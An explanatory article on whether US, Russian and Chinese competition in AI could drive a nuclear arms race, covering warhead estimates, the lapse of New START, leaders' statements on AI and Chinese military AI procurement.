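# Competition in artificial intelligence and the risk of a nuclear arms race between the United States, Russia and China

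## The three nuclear arsenals and why AI matters to them

The United States, Russia and China own about nine in ten of the world's nuclear warheads, and all three governments say they intend to lead in artificial intelligence (AI), or at least not to fall behind. Progress in AI by one state could lead another to doubt that its nuclear weapons would work when needed, and to build more of them. The result would be an *arms race*, in which each side enlarges or improves its forces because a rival has done so or because it expects the rival to. The likelihood of this depends on the size and make-up of the three arsenals, what their owners want from them, and the use of AI in question.

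### Warheads and the forces that carry them

None of the three governments publishes a full and current count of its warheads, so every public total is an estimate. The standard estimates come from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research organisation in Washington. Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda, who lead its nuclear work, also write the nuclear chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The two institutes' figures agree because the same people produce them, so one set does not independently confirm the other.

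For 2026, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a tally that they keep up to date, give these numbers:

| | Deployed | In storage | Military stockpile | Retired, awaiting dismantlement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | – | 620 |

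The military stockpile is all the warheads the armed forces hold for use. Deployed warheads are the ones on missiles or at air bases, and the American figure includes about 100 bombs at bases in Europe.

The American row is the most reliable, because Washington declassified its stockpile figure for September 2023 (3,748 warheads) and has retired a few since. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, put the Russian arsenal at about 4,600 warheads. It was the first such disclosure in more than three decades, and it led Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, to raise their estimate of Russia's shorter-range weapons. The Chinese row is the least certain. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, can reproduce the US Defense Department's figure of more than 600 warheads from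 the launchers they observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to newly built missile silos. The figure of 34 deployed Chinese warheads is based partly on what American officials have told them privately.

All three countries can deliver nuclear weapons from land, sea and air, an arrangement known as a triad. The United States has had one since the early 1960s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

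The main land-based weapon is the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which is kept in an underground silo or carried on a large truck. The United States deploys 400 ICBMs, all in silos and each with a single warhead. Russia has 327 launchers, many of them mobile, with about 892 deployed warheads, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). The Bulletin's *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) counts 475 launchers in China, more than either rival has, although many of the silos may still be empty. China also has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, a shorter-range missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

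Nuclear-powered submarines carry ballistic missiles and hide at sea. American submarine-launched missiles hold four or five warheads each on average. Russia has 13 missile submarines and about 704 deployed warheads for them, and China has six, with 72 missiles in total.

The air forces rely on heavy bombers, which carry bombs or missiles. American bombers have not been on nuclear alert since 1992, but hundreds of nuclear weapons are stored at their bases. About 200 are stored at Russian bomber bases. China has only recently restored a nuclear role to about 20 of its bombers.

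The three arsenals differ in readiness as much as in size. Russia keeps its silo and submarine missiles armed and able to launch within minutes, and the United States also keeps a large share of its deployed warheads on high alert. In peacetime, China stores nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles.

### What the weapons are for

The declared purpose of these forces is *nuclear deterrence*, which means preventing an attack by threatening a nuclear response that the attacker would find unbearable. Russia's official 2024 policy, for example, lists a ballistic missile attack on Russian territory among the events that could lead to a nuclear response.

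A threat to retaliate is empty if the first attack would destroy the weapons needed to retaliate. Planners therefore care most about the *second-strike force*, the nuclear weapons a country could still use after a nuclear attack. The usual example is a submarine on patrol, which could fire even after every base at home had been destroyed. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists several reasons why states modernise their arsenals, including ageing equipment, lobbying and the lack of treaties. Perhaps the most important reason it gives is the wish to keep a second-strike force secure while adversaries improve their weapons and defences.

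*Survivability* is the share of a nuclear force expected to escape destruction in an enemy first strike. If an attacker could expect to destroy 90 of 100 missiles, survivability would be 10 per cent. As a crude illustration, that rate would leave Russia with 440 warheads from its stockpile and China with 62. China's 62 would be of use only if crews could still move them from storage to a working missile. Any technology that makes nuclear weapons easier to find should therefore worry the owner of a small force first.

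*Counterforce* attacks target an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command systems, such as a field of missile silos, rather than its cities. Missiles that carry several warheads, each for a separate target, are well suited to these attacks. Kristensen and Korda point out that a single one could knock out the missiles in as many as ten silos. In a crisis, a government with missiles in silos may feel pressed to fire them before it loses them.

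*Strategic stability* is a condition in which no side gains by striking first in a crisis or by rapidly enlarging its nuclear force. Two countries are roughly in this position when neither can find the other's nuclear-armed submarines, because those submarines could still retaliate after a surprise attack, even if the attacker had a hundred more warheads.

The *security dilemma* tends to upset stability. Steps one state takes for its own defence make another less secure and provoke a response, even if neither is planning an attack. Missile defence is the standard example. The United States presents its interceptors as protection, but Russian leaders have long believed that the interceptors could one day weaken a Russian retaliatory strike. Kristensen and colleagues count that belief among the motives for Russia's nuclear modernisation.

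### What New START limited, and what ended with it

Until February 2026, the New START treaty limited part of this rivalry. The United States and Russia concluded it in 2010, and it entered into force in February 2011. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range (strategic) warheads, 700 deployed launchers (ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers), and 800 launchers in all, deployed or not. The limit of 800 was meant to stop either country from keeping many spare launchers that it could use to quickly exceed the other limits.

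The estimates above for deployed warheads exceed 1,550, but that does not show that either country cheated. Under the treaty, each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry, whereas Kristensen and his colleagues count all the weapons kept ready at bomber bases. The treaty also did not cover warheads in storage, Russia's roughly 1,800 shorter-range weapons, or any of China's arsenal.

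To verify compliance, inspectors could visit the other side's nuclear bases at short notice, and the two governments regularly exchanged data and notifications about the number and status of their weapons, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, inspectors made eighteen visits a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. The two sides also shared telemetry, the technical data that a missile transmits in flight, and a joint commission dealt with disputes. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means", the satellites and other remote sensors it used to monitor the other side.

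Most of this had stopped well before the treaty expired. In early 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the United States responded with countermeasures. Russia's last declaration, from September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads on 540 launchers, one warhead below the limit. After that, the United States relied on satellites and similar sources, and its knowledge became less exact. The State Department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but could not rule out that it had slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year.

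On 5 February 2026, the legal ceilings lapsed, along with a right to inspections and data that neither side was still using. The promise not to interfere with satellites, which had become the main means of counting weapons, also lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* records concern among experts about that loss. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that, for the first time since 1972, no treaty caps strategic nuclear weapons.

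Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe New START's central limits for another year, without verification. On the day the treaty expired, President Donald Trump wrote that the two countries should negotiate a new and modernised treaty instead of extending it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), Russian officials said six days later that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary, turned down the Russian offer and called New START a "bad deal". No successor has followed, although the US, Russian and Chinese presidents, meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Eyal observes in *Why the world faces a new nuclear arms race* (2026) that all three countries are still upgrading and expanding their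 arsenals.

Without the treaty, the United States and Russia could each deploy more weapons without building any, by moving stored warheads onto existing missiles and bombers. This could increase Russia's deployed total by up to 60 per cent. Loading the extra weapons would take hours or days for bombers, months for submarines and several years for ICBMs. The Federation of American Scientists thinks it highly unlikely that either country would load as many as it could. But it expects planners with less information to assume the worst and spend more on whatever seems to promise security, including missile defence and AI.

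### Three competitions under one name

The phrase "AI arms race" covers at least three activities, which differ in who competes and what the competitors are trying to build.

One form of AI competition is commercial competition in *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies, chiefly American and Chinese, train these models and sell them for writing software, answering questions, research and office work. Governments sometimes intervene, but most of the customers are civilian.

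Countries also compete in military uses of AI. Armed forces want AI to steer drones, sort intelligence, plan operations and manage supplies. Defence ministries buy these systems and judge them by how well they perform against an enemy.

The smallest of the three, and the one closest to nuclear arms, is AI used in or against nuclear forces. A country can use AI in its own system, above all in its *nuclear command and control*: the sensors, communications, people and procedures through which it detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. It can also use AI against another country's forces, for example to search satellite images for mobile missile launchers. Kristensen and Korda write that AI already contributes to many command systems, and that its main role is probably in support work (such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance, running training simulators and routine monitoring)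 rather than in targeting, crisis advice or the authority to launch. They present this as an assumption, given the heavy secrecy in all the nuclear-armed states.

The three activities can share technology, and a model trained for office work may end up in an intelligence agency, but a commercial lead is not the same as a military one. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that armed forces gain an advantage from new technology mostly by working it into training, doctrine and routine, rather than by inventing it. This process is slow, so a country could have the best models in the world and an army that has barely learned to use them.

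Partly for such reasons, most scholars of the subject resist the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. She found broad agreement that AI is a general-purpose technology, used throughout the economy and society, rather than a specific weapon system. A warhead has one use, and New START could limit deployed warheads to 1,550 because inspectors could check how many a missile carried. AI has no comparable unit to count. Software is also hard to detect from outside, and private companies develop much of it. Some advances in AI threaten nobody. Better diagnostic software in Chinese hospitals, for example, doesn't make Americans less safe.

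The same scholars accept that competition in AI can include an arms race in its military applications. Autonomous drone swarms and systems for tracking submarines are military equipment like any other. A rival can match them, develop countermeasures or, if they endanger its nuclear weapons, build more nuclear weapons.

Civilian competition in AI can also be dangerous, even though it is not strictly an arms race. Some of the works in Hatz's review prefer to call it a "technology race" and find risks in it. Stafford and colleagues built a model that combines the security dilemma of nuclear rivals with the advantage of coming first in a race for patents. In their model, closely matched competitors were particularly dangerous, and spending on safety could even raise the risk because it encouraged competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. Barnhart, also reviewed by Hatz, draws a parallel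 with the American and Soviet space programmes, in which prestige drove much of the effort. Governments can race for a technology because they believe the winner will gain power over the loser, whether or not they are right.

### Routes from AI to nuclear arms

Competition in AI could add to nuclear arms in several ways:

- AI could help to find mobile missiles and submarines, and a state that doubts the survivability of its force might enlarge it.
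- AI could improve missile defences, and a rival might add warheads or new kinds of missile to get through them.
- AI in warning and command systems could shorten the time for decisions, and states might keep more weapons ready to fire.
- A state whose conventional forces fall behind in military AI might rely more heavily on its nuclear weapons.
- A state that expects a rival's frontier AI to bring a decisive military advantage might build up its nuclear force as insurance.

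## What Russian, Chinese and American leaders say about leading in AI

A state that builds up its nuclear force to guard against a rival's AI must first judge what the rival intends. Speeches by the rival's leaders are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are also easy to misread, because presidents adjust what they say about AI to suit their audience, whether that is schoolchildren, bankers, foreign customers or other presidents.

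### Russia

The best-known sentence by any leader about AI is Putin's. On 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, he told pupils at a televised "open lesson" in Yaroslavl that whoever came to lead in AI would become "the ruler of the world", in the translation published by the American news site GantNews.

Putin added that it would be better if no particular "pair of hands" gained a monopoly. He said that if Russia became the leader, it would share its technology with the rest of the world, as it did with nuclear technology. AP's *Putin* (2017) reports both points in a different translation, which calls a monopoly "strongly undesirable". Russia shares nuclear technology largely by selling power reactors, so the promise was partly an offer to sell AI technology.

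Putin made his remark about AI at a lesson on choosing a career, which the organisers expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online. His opening remarks, which Kremlin.ru's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) reproduces in English, were about competition and did not mention AI. He told the pupils that some countries had far more people than Russia and others had better technology and administration, so Russia needed major advances to keep its sovereignty. He added that he meant competitors, not enemies. The remark about AI came later in the event, and he announced no programme with it. Russia adopted its first national AI strategy in October 2019.

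Putin returned to the subject several times in late 2026, including at a press conference in Shenzhen on 19 November, after meeting Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president. RT's *Путин заявил о глобальном преимуществе России в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026) reports that he claimed a "global advantage" for Russia in AI. Lenta.ru's *Путин назвал преимущество России при развитии ИИ* (2026) explains that the advantage was energy. Data centres need a great deal of electricity, and Putin pointed to Russia's civil nuclear industry, oil and gas, hydropower and renewable sources. He said these made Russia a good partner for the many countries that wanted to develop AI. His argument did not address the quality of Russian models or chips.

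At the same press conference, Putin also spoke about the dangers. The headline of RT's *Путин назвал безопасность главным условием развития ИИ* (2026) says he called safety the main condition for developing AI, but the words RT quotes are milder. He said that he, Trump and Xi had broadly agreed to pay attention to certain uses of AI so that these would not threaten security. The Russian word *bezopasnost* means both "safety" and "security", so it is unclear whether he was worried about faulty systems or hostile ones.

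A week later, on 26 November, Putin spoke in Moscow at the annual AI conference of Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that develops its own AI models. According to ПРАЙМ's *Путин выступил на конференции Сбера по искусственному интеллекту* (2026), the audience included Sberbank's chief, several ministers, the head of the oil company Gazprom Neft and the president of Kazakhstan. Putin said that as AI systems became more autonomous, AI could become an even more powerful tool for creating things or doing harm, including in the military sphere.

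Most of Putin's speech was about money and independence. According to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), he complained that the most advanced models cost more and more, and that catching up would take huge new investment. He said commercial success was "most likely not guaranteed" and that banks lending to such projects were taking a risk. He also warned that Russia must never let somebody abroad be able to "press a button" and make everything stop working. *Путин выступил на конференции «Путешествие в мир искусственного интеллекта». Главное* (Шилова, 2026) reports that he proposed a new version of the national AI strategy, to run until 2036.

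Putin's most direct statement about AI in the armed forces came on 5 December in St Petersburg, where he met young scientists and the winners of a national skills contest, the kind of people the arms industry would like to hire. He said the Defence Ministry was renewing old structures and opening new lines of work, above all with AI. РИА Новости's *Путин отметил использование ИИ в ВС России в процессах управления войсками* (2026) quotes him as saying that this applied to the command of troops and the search for new means of warfare. In the quoted passage he named no weapon, budget or date, and he did not mention nuclear forces.

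### China

In July 2017, six weeks before Putin's open lesson, China's cabinet, the State Council, published a *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. Under the plan, China would match the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025, and become the world's "primary" centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council also set targets for the size of the core AI industry: 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030.

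The Chinese word translated as "primary", *zhuyao*, can also mean "major", and Chinese has no articles, so the phrase could mean either "the primary" or "a major". But the plan also calls for Chinese AI theory, technology and applications to reach a world-leading level by 2030, so the usual summary, that China plans to lead the world by 2030, is fair. Most of the plan deals with industry, research, education and public services. One part covers the exchange of technology between civilian and military users, and lists command decisions and defence equipment among the applications.

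The plan is better evidence of intent than a remark to schoolchildren, because the ministries, provincial governments and companies that read it could expect money or promotion for meeting its targets.

In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that AI was a strategic technology and that developing it would help China gain the initiative in global technological competition. Speaking to the Politburo again in April 2025, he urged officials to acknowledge where China lagged behind, called for self-reliance in chips and basic software, and warned that AI carried unprecedented risks.

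Chinese leaders talk more about cooperation when they address foreigners. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang opened a conference in Shanghai by presenting a global action plan for governing AI and proposing a World AI Cooperation Organization. 中华网's *普京：AI会带来很大好处也存在风险 俄方欢迎中方倡议* (2026) reports that at the Eastern Economic Forum, a Russian business conference held that September, Putin spoke of both the benefits and the risks of AI and welcomed a Chinese initiative.

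Xi repeated this position at the White House during a state visit on 24 September 2026, saying that China and the United States had the ability and the duty to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), it was the first time the two presidents had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

Xi's phrase is much looser than a *human in the loop* rule, which requires a person to make a specified decision, such as whether to use nuclear weapons. He was speaking about the development of AI in general and did not name any decision that machines should never make. China also had a commercial interest in sounding responsible. It objects to American export controls on advanced chips, and the American government might be more willing to relax them if it worried less about Chinese AI.

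### The United States

The White House published the American counterpart to the Chinese plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. Its introduction states, in wording much like Putin's, that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. Most of the measures that follow are domestic or commercial, such as lighter regulation, quicker permits for data centres and more exports of American AI to friendly countries.

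The plan is about a race, but it mentions China only twice, and neither mention concerns Beijing's political goals, according to Dodge and Hochberg (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They write for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that favours strong nuclear forces, and they mean this as a criticism. A Chinese reader might find it mildly reassuring, since it suggests that the White House was thinking about markets at least as much as about war.

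In February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety.

President Trump's statements varied more in the autumn of 2026. On the day of Xi's visit, he wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times took this as a sign that he would keep opposing guardrails. The words alone could also mean that he wanted to preserve the American lead, or even for AI to stop developing, so an analyst in Beijing would have had to guess which he meant.

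Within about ten days Trump had accepted some management of the risks, at least in form. He met the heads of AI companies at the White House and said that they had signed a voluntary accord to, in effect, police themselves. He also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official correspondence. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

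The Super Intelligence Force is a committee, though its name suggests a branch of the armed forces like the US Space Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. His three vice-chairs are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles competition and consumer protection, the head of the government's personnel office, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out the next day that Trump had not said what powers the committee would have.

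The charter of the Super Intelligence Force requires its members to plan for threats that AI makes possible and to prevent overregulation, according to *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026). Their first report, on risks and opportunities, is due within 120 days.

Clayton has been clearer than the president, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high." In September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had proposed a coordinated slowdown so that developers could evaluate new models properly, and the heads of two rival companies supported the idea. Clayton rejected it on television, saying no American should think it a good strategy.

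### How a speech reaches a rival's budget

Before a foreign leader's words can affect military spending, a reporter chooses a quotation, a translator translates it, an analyst uses it to assess a threat, and an official cites the assessment when asking for money. The meaning can change at each step. The 2017 Putin quotation went through all four steps in the United States.

Reporters emphasized Putin's most dramatic claim, that whoever made a breakthrough in AI would dominate the world. AP opened its story with it and placed his remarks about monopoly and sharing further down. Putin had not said that Russia would be the leader, but three days later Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, noted that "more excitable outlets" had already turned the sentence into a Russian plan to take over the world with AI.

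Translation did little harm in this case. Putin's phrase was *vlastelin mira*, and "ruler of the world" is a reasonable rendering, although it loses the storybook tone. (*Vlastelin* is also the "Lord" in the Russian title of *The Lord of the Rings*.)

Putin's speech of 26 November 2026 was reported less accurately. He called AI a potential *orudie*, a tool. The headline from the Russian state news agency РИА Новости, *ИИ может стать еще более мощным оружием в руках человека, заявил Путин* (2026), uses *oruzhie*, a weapon, which differs by one letter in Russian, though the article itself quotes him correctly. Sputnik, the foreign-language service of the same state media group, then reported in English that AI could become "an even more powerful weapon in human hands" and left out the half of the sentence about creation. An American analyst who relied on the English version would find something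 close to a threat, where Putin had made a fairly ordinary observation about technology.

Analysts have to judge what a rival wants as well as what it can do. Satellite images don't show intentions, so a vivid sentence from a president is valuable. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a background report that the Congressional Research Service first issued in 2018, places Putin's sentence straight after China's 2017 plan and treats it as an announcement that Russia intended to pursue AI. The report leaves out that he was speaking to schoolchildren and offered to share the technology. A member of Congress who read the two items together would naturally take them as the same kind of evidence, although China's was a government plan with deadlines and Putin's was a remark at a careers event.

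The Pentagon warned in the public summary of its 2018 AI strategy that Chinese and Russian investment in military AI threatened to erode American advantages. In March 2019 it asked Congress for $927 million for AI and machine learning in the next financial year.

Putin's remark probably did more to help sell the spending in that request than to cause it. The remark came from an adversary and made the argument for AI in one line. The Pentagon had already started Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse drone video, in April 2017, four months before the open lesson. China's plan, with its dates and sums of money, gave American officials a much better reason to worry than the remark did.

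Dodge and Hochberg treat even China's calls for international rules on AI as evidence of a threat. They argue that China makes these calls because it is behind and wants to slow everyone else down, and because it intends to cheat while Americans obey the rules. They conclude that the United States should deny China the technology and go "as quickly as possible".

The second half of their argument about motive is plausible, because a country that is behind gains from a general slowdown. But it would gain whether or not it meant to keep its promises, so the proposal does not show that Beijing plans to cheat. Dodge and Hochberg rely on China's record in trade agreements and on German and Soviet breaches of earlier arms treaties, which is evidence about other agreements and, in the second case, other governments. Reading speeches this way also extends the security dilemma from weapons to statements.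 If an analyst treats a boast as proof of ambition and an offer of restraint as proof of deceit, nothing a rival's leader says can reduce the threat assessment.

### How much the statements reveal

Outsiders learn more from statements that embarrass the speaker or are backed by money than from boasts, as Putin's claims of November 2026 show. At a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he was in effect advertising Russian energy. The headline of Москва 24's *Путин* (2026), that Russia has the electricity to develop AI, is a more accurate summary than "global advantage". A week later, in front of bankers and ministers who would have to find the money, he dwelt on the rising cost of the best models and the danger of depending on foreigners, problems he had little to gain by exaggerating.

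Outside evidence supports the gloomier speech. In 2024 the British news company Tortoise Media ranked Russia 31st of 83 countries in its index of AI investment, innovation and use, behind India and Brazil as well as the United States and China. Western sanctions also restrict Russia's purchases of advanced chips. More than nine years after Putin spoke of ruling the world, no Russian company is among the leading developers of frontier AI. Putin said at the Sberbank conference that Russian researchers were among the most cited in the field, but highly cited research does not make up for a shortage of computing power.

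American and Chinese claims to leadership in AI have more substance than Russian ones. In January 2025 Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure. Dodge and Hochberg write that actual spending has fallen well short of that, so the figure was partly salesmanship. (They disclose that the AI model Claude wrote most of their account of recent events, which they then edited.) The same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it had reportedly trained for under $6 million. The model was good enough at many tasks that investors sold shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia, cutting its value by about $589 billion in a day. The United States keeps a large lead in computing power, but planners in each country have solid reasons to take the other's ambitions seriously, whatever its president says.

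A theme that a leader repeats to different audiences probably reflects a real concern. Putin's recurring theme is dependence. He told schoolchildren in 2017 that Russia needed new advances to keep its sovereignty. In June 2026 he predicted that countries with a full set of their own AI, autonomous systems and digital platforms would become centres of sovereignty in a world of several powers. In November he expressed worry about the foreign "button" and about models trained on foreign values. These remarks sound more like the fears of a country that is behind than like a plan to rule the world. Xi's call for self-reliance in chips expresses a similar fear, though China's industry is much stronger than Russia's. Trump has changed his tone on guardrails but not on staying ahead.

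A country that builds its own AI defensively, for fear of being cut off, may still put it into weapons, and Putin said on 5 December that Russia was doing so. That statement deserves more weight than the 2017 remark because it describes work already under way, which foreign intelligence services can check.

In their reported remarks on AI, Putin, Xi and Trump do not propose building more nuclear weapons because of a rival's progress, so nuclear planners can learn little from them. When Putin links AI with nuclear technology, he is talking about power stations. Russia's weakness in AI is more worrying. Its government has thousands of warheads but no frontier AI company, which gives it an obvious reason to rely more on the warheads if it comes to believe that AI is deciding conventional wars.

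## Military AI plans in China, Russia and the United States

Foreign intelligence services can check whether an army is buying and using AI, but the public must rely on evidence of very uneven quality. An article in a military journal shows what its author wants the armed forces to do. A tender, in which a military unit invites companies to bid for work, shows that the unit wanted something and probably had money for it. A contract award shows that it found a supplier. A parade exhibit shows that an object exists, though it may be only a shell. Only an exercise, a war or a piece of wreckage can show that soldiers have a working system. Most public evidence about China consists of articles and tenders.

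### What Chinese military texts mean by intelligentized warfare

*Intelligentized warfare* is the Chinese military's term for war in which armed forces build AI into their weapons, intelligence and command. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington, trace the idea to how Chinese leaders describe the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The leaders describe a progression from mechanization (vehicles and machinery) to informatization (networks and data) and then to intelligentization (AI and other new technologies). The PLA has not finished with networks and data, so it is working on them and on AI at the same time.

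PLA doctrine treats information as the decisive element of modern war. Under a theory called system destruction warfare, the PLA would try to paralyse an enemy by striking the sensors, communications and command posts that connect its forces. A related concept, multi-domain precision warfare, calls for using AI to find the weak points. In a war over Taiwan, for example, software might combine satellite images, radar and radio signals to identify the American ship relaying data to the rest of a fleet, and Chinese commanders would attack that ship first.

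Official Chinese documents confirm the move toward AI-enabled warfare but give little detail. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". In its 2022 congress report, the Communist Party told the armed forces to study how such wars work, and the PLA's published 2027 goal is to speed up mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together. These texts carry more weight than a journal article because officers' careers depend on following them. But they do not list equipment, and Beijing has kept the main requirements of the 2027 goal secret, according to the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025).

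The newest edition of the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on Chinese military power, published on 23 December 2025, describes China as accelerating its work on military AI. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) highlighted the report's judgement that China had been catching up with the United States in generative AI, which produces text and images. The Pentagon also found that American restrictions on advanced chips had held back China's AI industry, though smugglers had probably supplied American chips to DeepSeek and Huawei, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted.

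Readers cannot check the intelligence behind these judgements, and the Pentagon asks Congress for money to meet the threat it describes. Still, the report is not uniformly alarming. In *Latest Pentagon Report*, a commentary on the new edition, Erickson (2026) sums up its theme as simultaneous disruption and progress, with purges and corruption investigations across China's military leadership and arms industry while the build-up for a war over Taiwan continues.

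### What the PLA has tried to buy

The most detailed public evidence comes from the PLA's tenders. Probasco and her colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related tenders published in 2023 and 2024. They translated these with a language model, then read a large share themselves and checked the original Chinese of those they analysed.

Many of the tenders were for *decision support systems*, software that gathers information and suggests what a commander should do. One unit wanted to predict international events from news and other public sources. Another wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA hopes such software will make up for weaknesses it sees in its own officers.

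Other requests targeted American strengths. Units asked for AI that could pick out submarines from sonar recordings, identify ships by combining data from several sensors, and work out the orbits of satellites. Other orders were for propaganda tools, including a "deepfake" system that would swap faces in videos and hold a library of source material in at least ten languages. One unit wanted portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet.

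Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments and prototypes. The researchers found no request for a major weapon system, but they had no access to classified tenders, which presumably cover the most sensitive projects. They did not count the requests by type because many were too vague to categorize. Some of the space tenders used a word that can mean either a target or an object to be observed. Outsiders cannot easily check the researchers' interpretation, because the documents are no longer online and the researchers withheld citations to individual tenders due to their sensitivity.

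Contract awards are better evidence. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 award notices from the same two years, in which 1,560 organisations won contracts. Of the 338 that won at least two, nearly three-quarters were newer suppliers that reported no state ownership. But state-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing ties to the PLA still took eleven of the top fifteen places. The PLA is therefore buying from China's commercial AI industry while keeping its traditional suppliers. However, an award does not show that the product worked, or that anyone outside the unit that ordered it has used it.

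### Chinese language models in military hands

PLA units can download commercial language models instead of waiting for the arms industry to build systems for them. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes tenders that name particular models. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber range, a practice network for hackers, that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" functions. In May a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which American law bars from export to China, to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. In August another unit wanted DeepSeek for translation, document writing and flight path analysis. Another tender was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles.

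McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA "is deploying" these models for military uses, but later concede that their documents do not support comprehensive claims about adoption. The later statement is safer to rely on, because a tender records only an intention to buy. They were also writing in support of tighter controls on chip exports, which Congress was about to discuss.

In November 2026 two committees of the House of Representatives published similar findings. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) summarises them from news agency copy. The committees cited procurement records for DeepSeek and Qwen in cyber training and for servers to run such models in a command system. Some of the military's uses of AI were ordinary, such as writing up medical records. The committees also reported that people linked to a military cyber intelligence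 unit had repeatedly visited the Beijing headquarters of the AI developer Zhipu, most recently in August. What the visitors discussed is unknown.

American models may also be helping China's military. Chinese military researchers have used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence, according to *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026). Training one model on another's answers, known as distillation, can pass on some of the second model's abilities without any chip or model file crossing a border. In this case, commercial competition in *frontier AI* contributes directly to military competition, although mainly through tools for analysts, programmers and hackers.

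### The aircraft on parade

At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, China showed underwater drones, unmanned ground vehicles and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that these machines, rather than tanks or marching troops, drew most of the attention.

The parade showed that Chinese designers had built full-size vehicles, or convincing models of them, and that the leadership wanted foreigners to know. It revealed little about the software an aircraft accompanying a fighter needs to keep formation, follow a pilot's changing orders and cope when the enemy jams its radio. To judge the aircraft's progress, an analyst would look for repeated flights with combat squadrons.

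### Which Chinese plans touch nuclear forces

Little of this concerns nuclear weapons directly. But the think tank CNAS warns in *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) that AI in conventional systems can also be dangerous if those systems become entangled with nuclear ones. One example is an AI-assisted strike on a satellite that carries both ordinary military messages and nuclear orders.

The PLA's doctrine of attacking sensors and command systems creates that danger of entanglement even if the PLA is planning only for conventional war. The procurement tenders for submarine detection are more relevant to nuclear forces. Their likely purpose is to find the American submarines that would fight near Taiwan, but better sonar analysis could in principle help find missile submarines too. Deepfakes, translation and medical records have no obvious bearing on nuclear forces.

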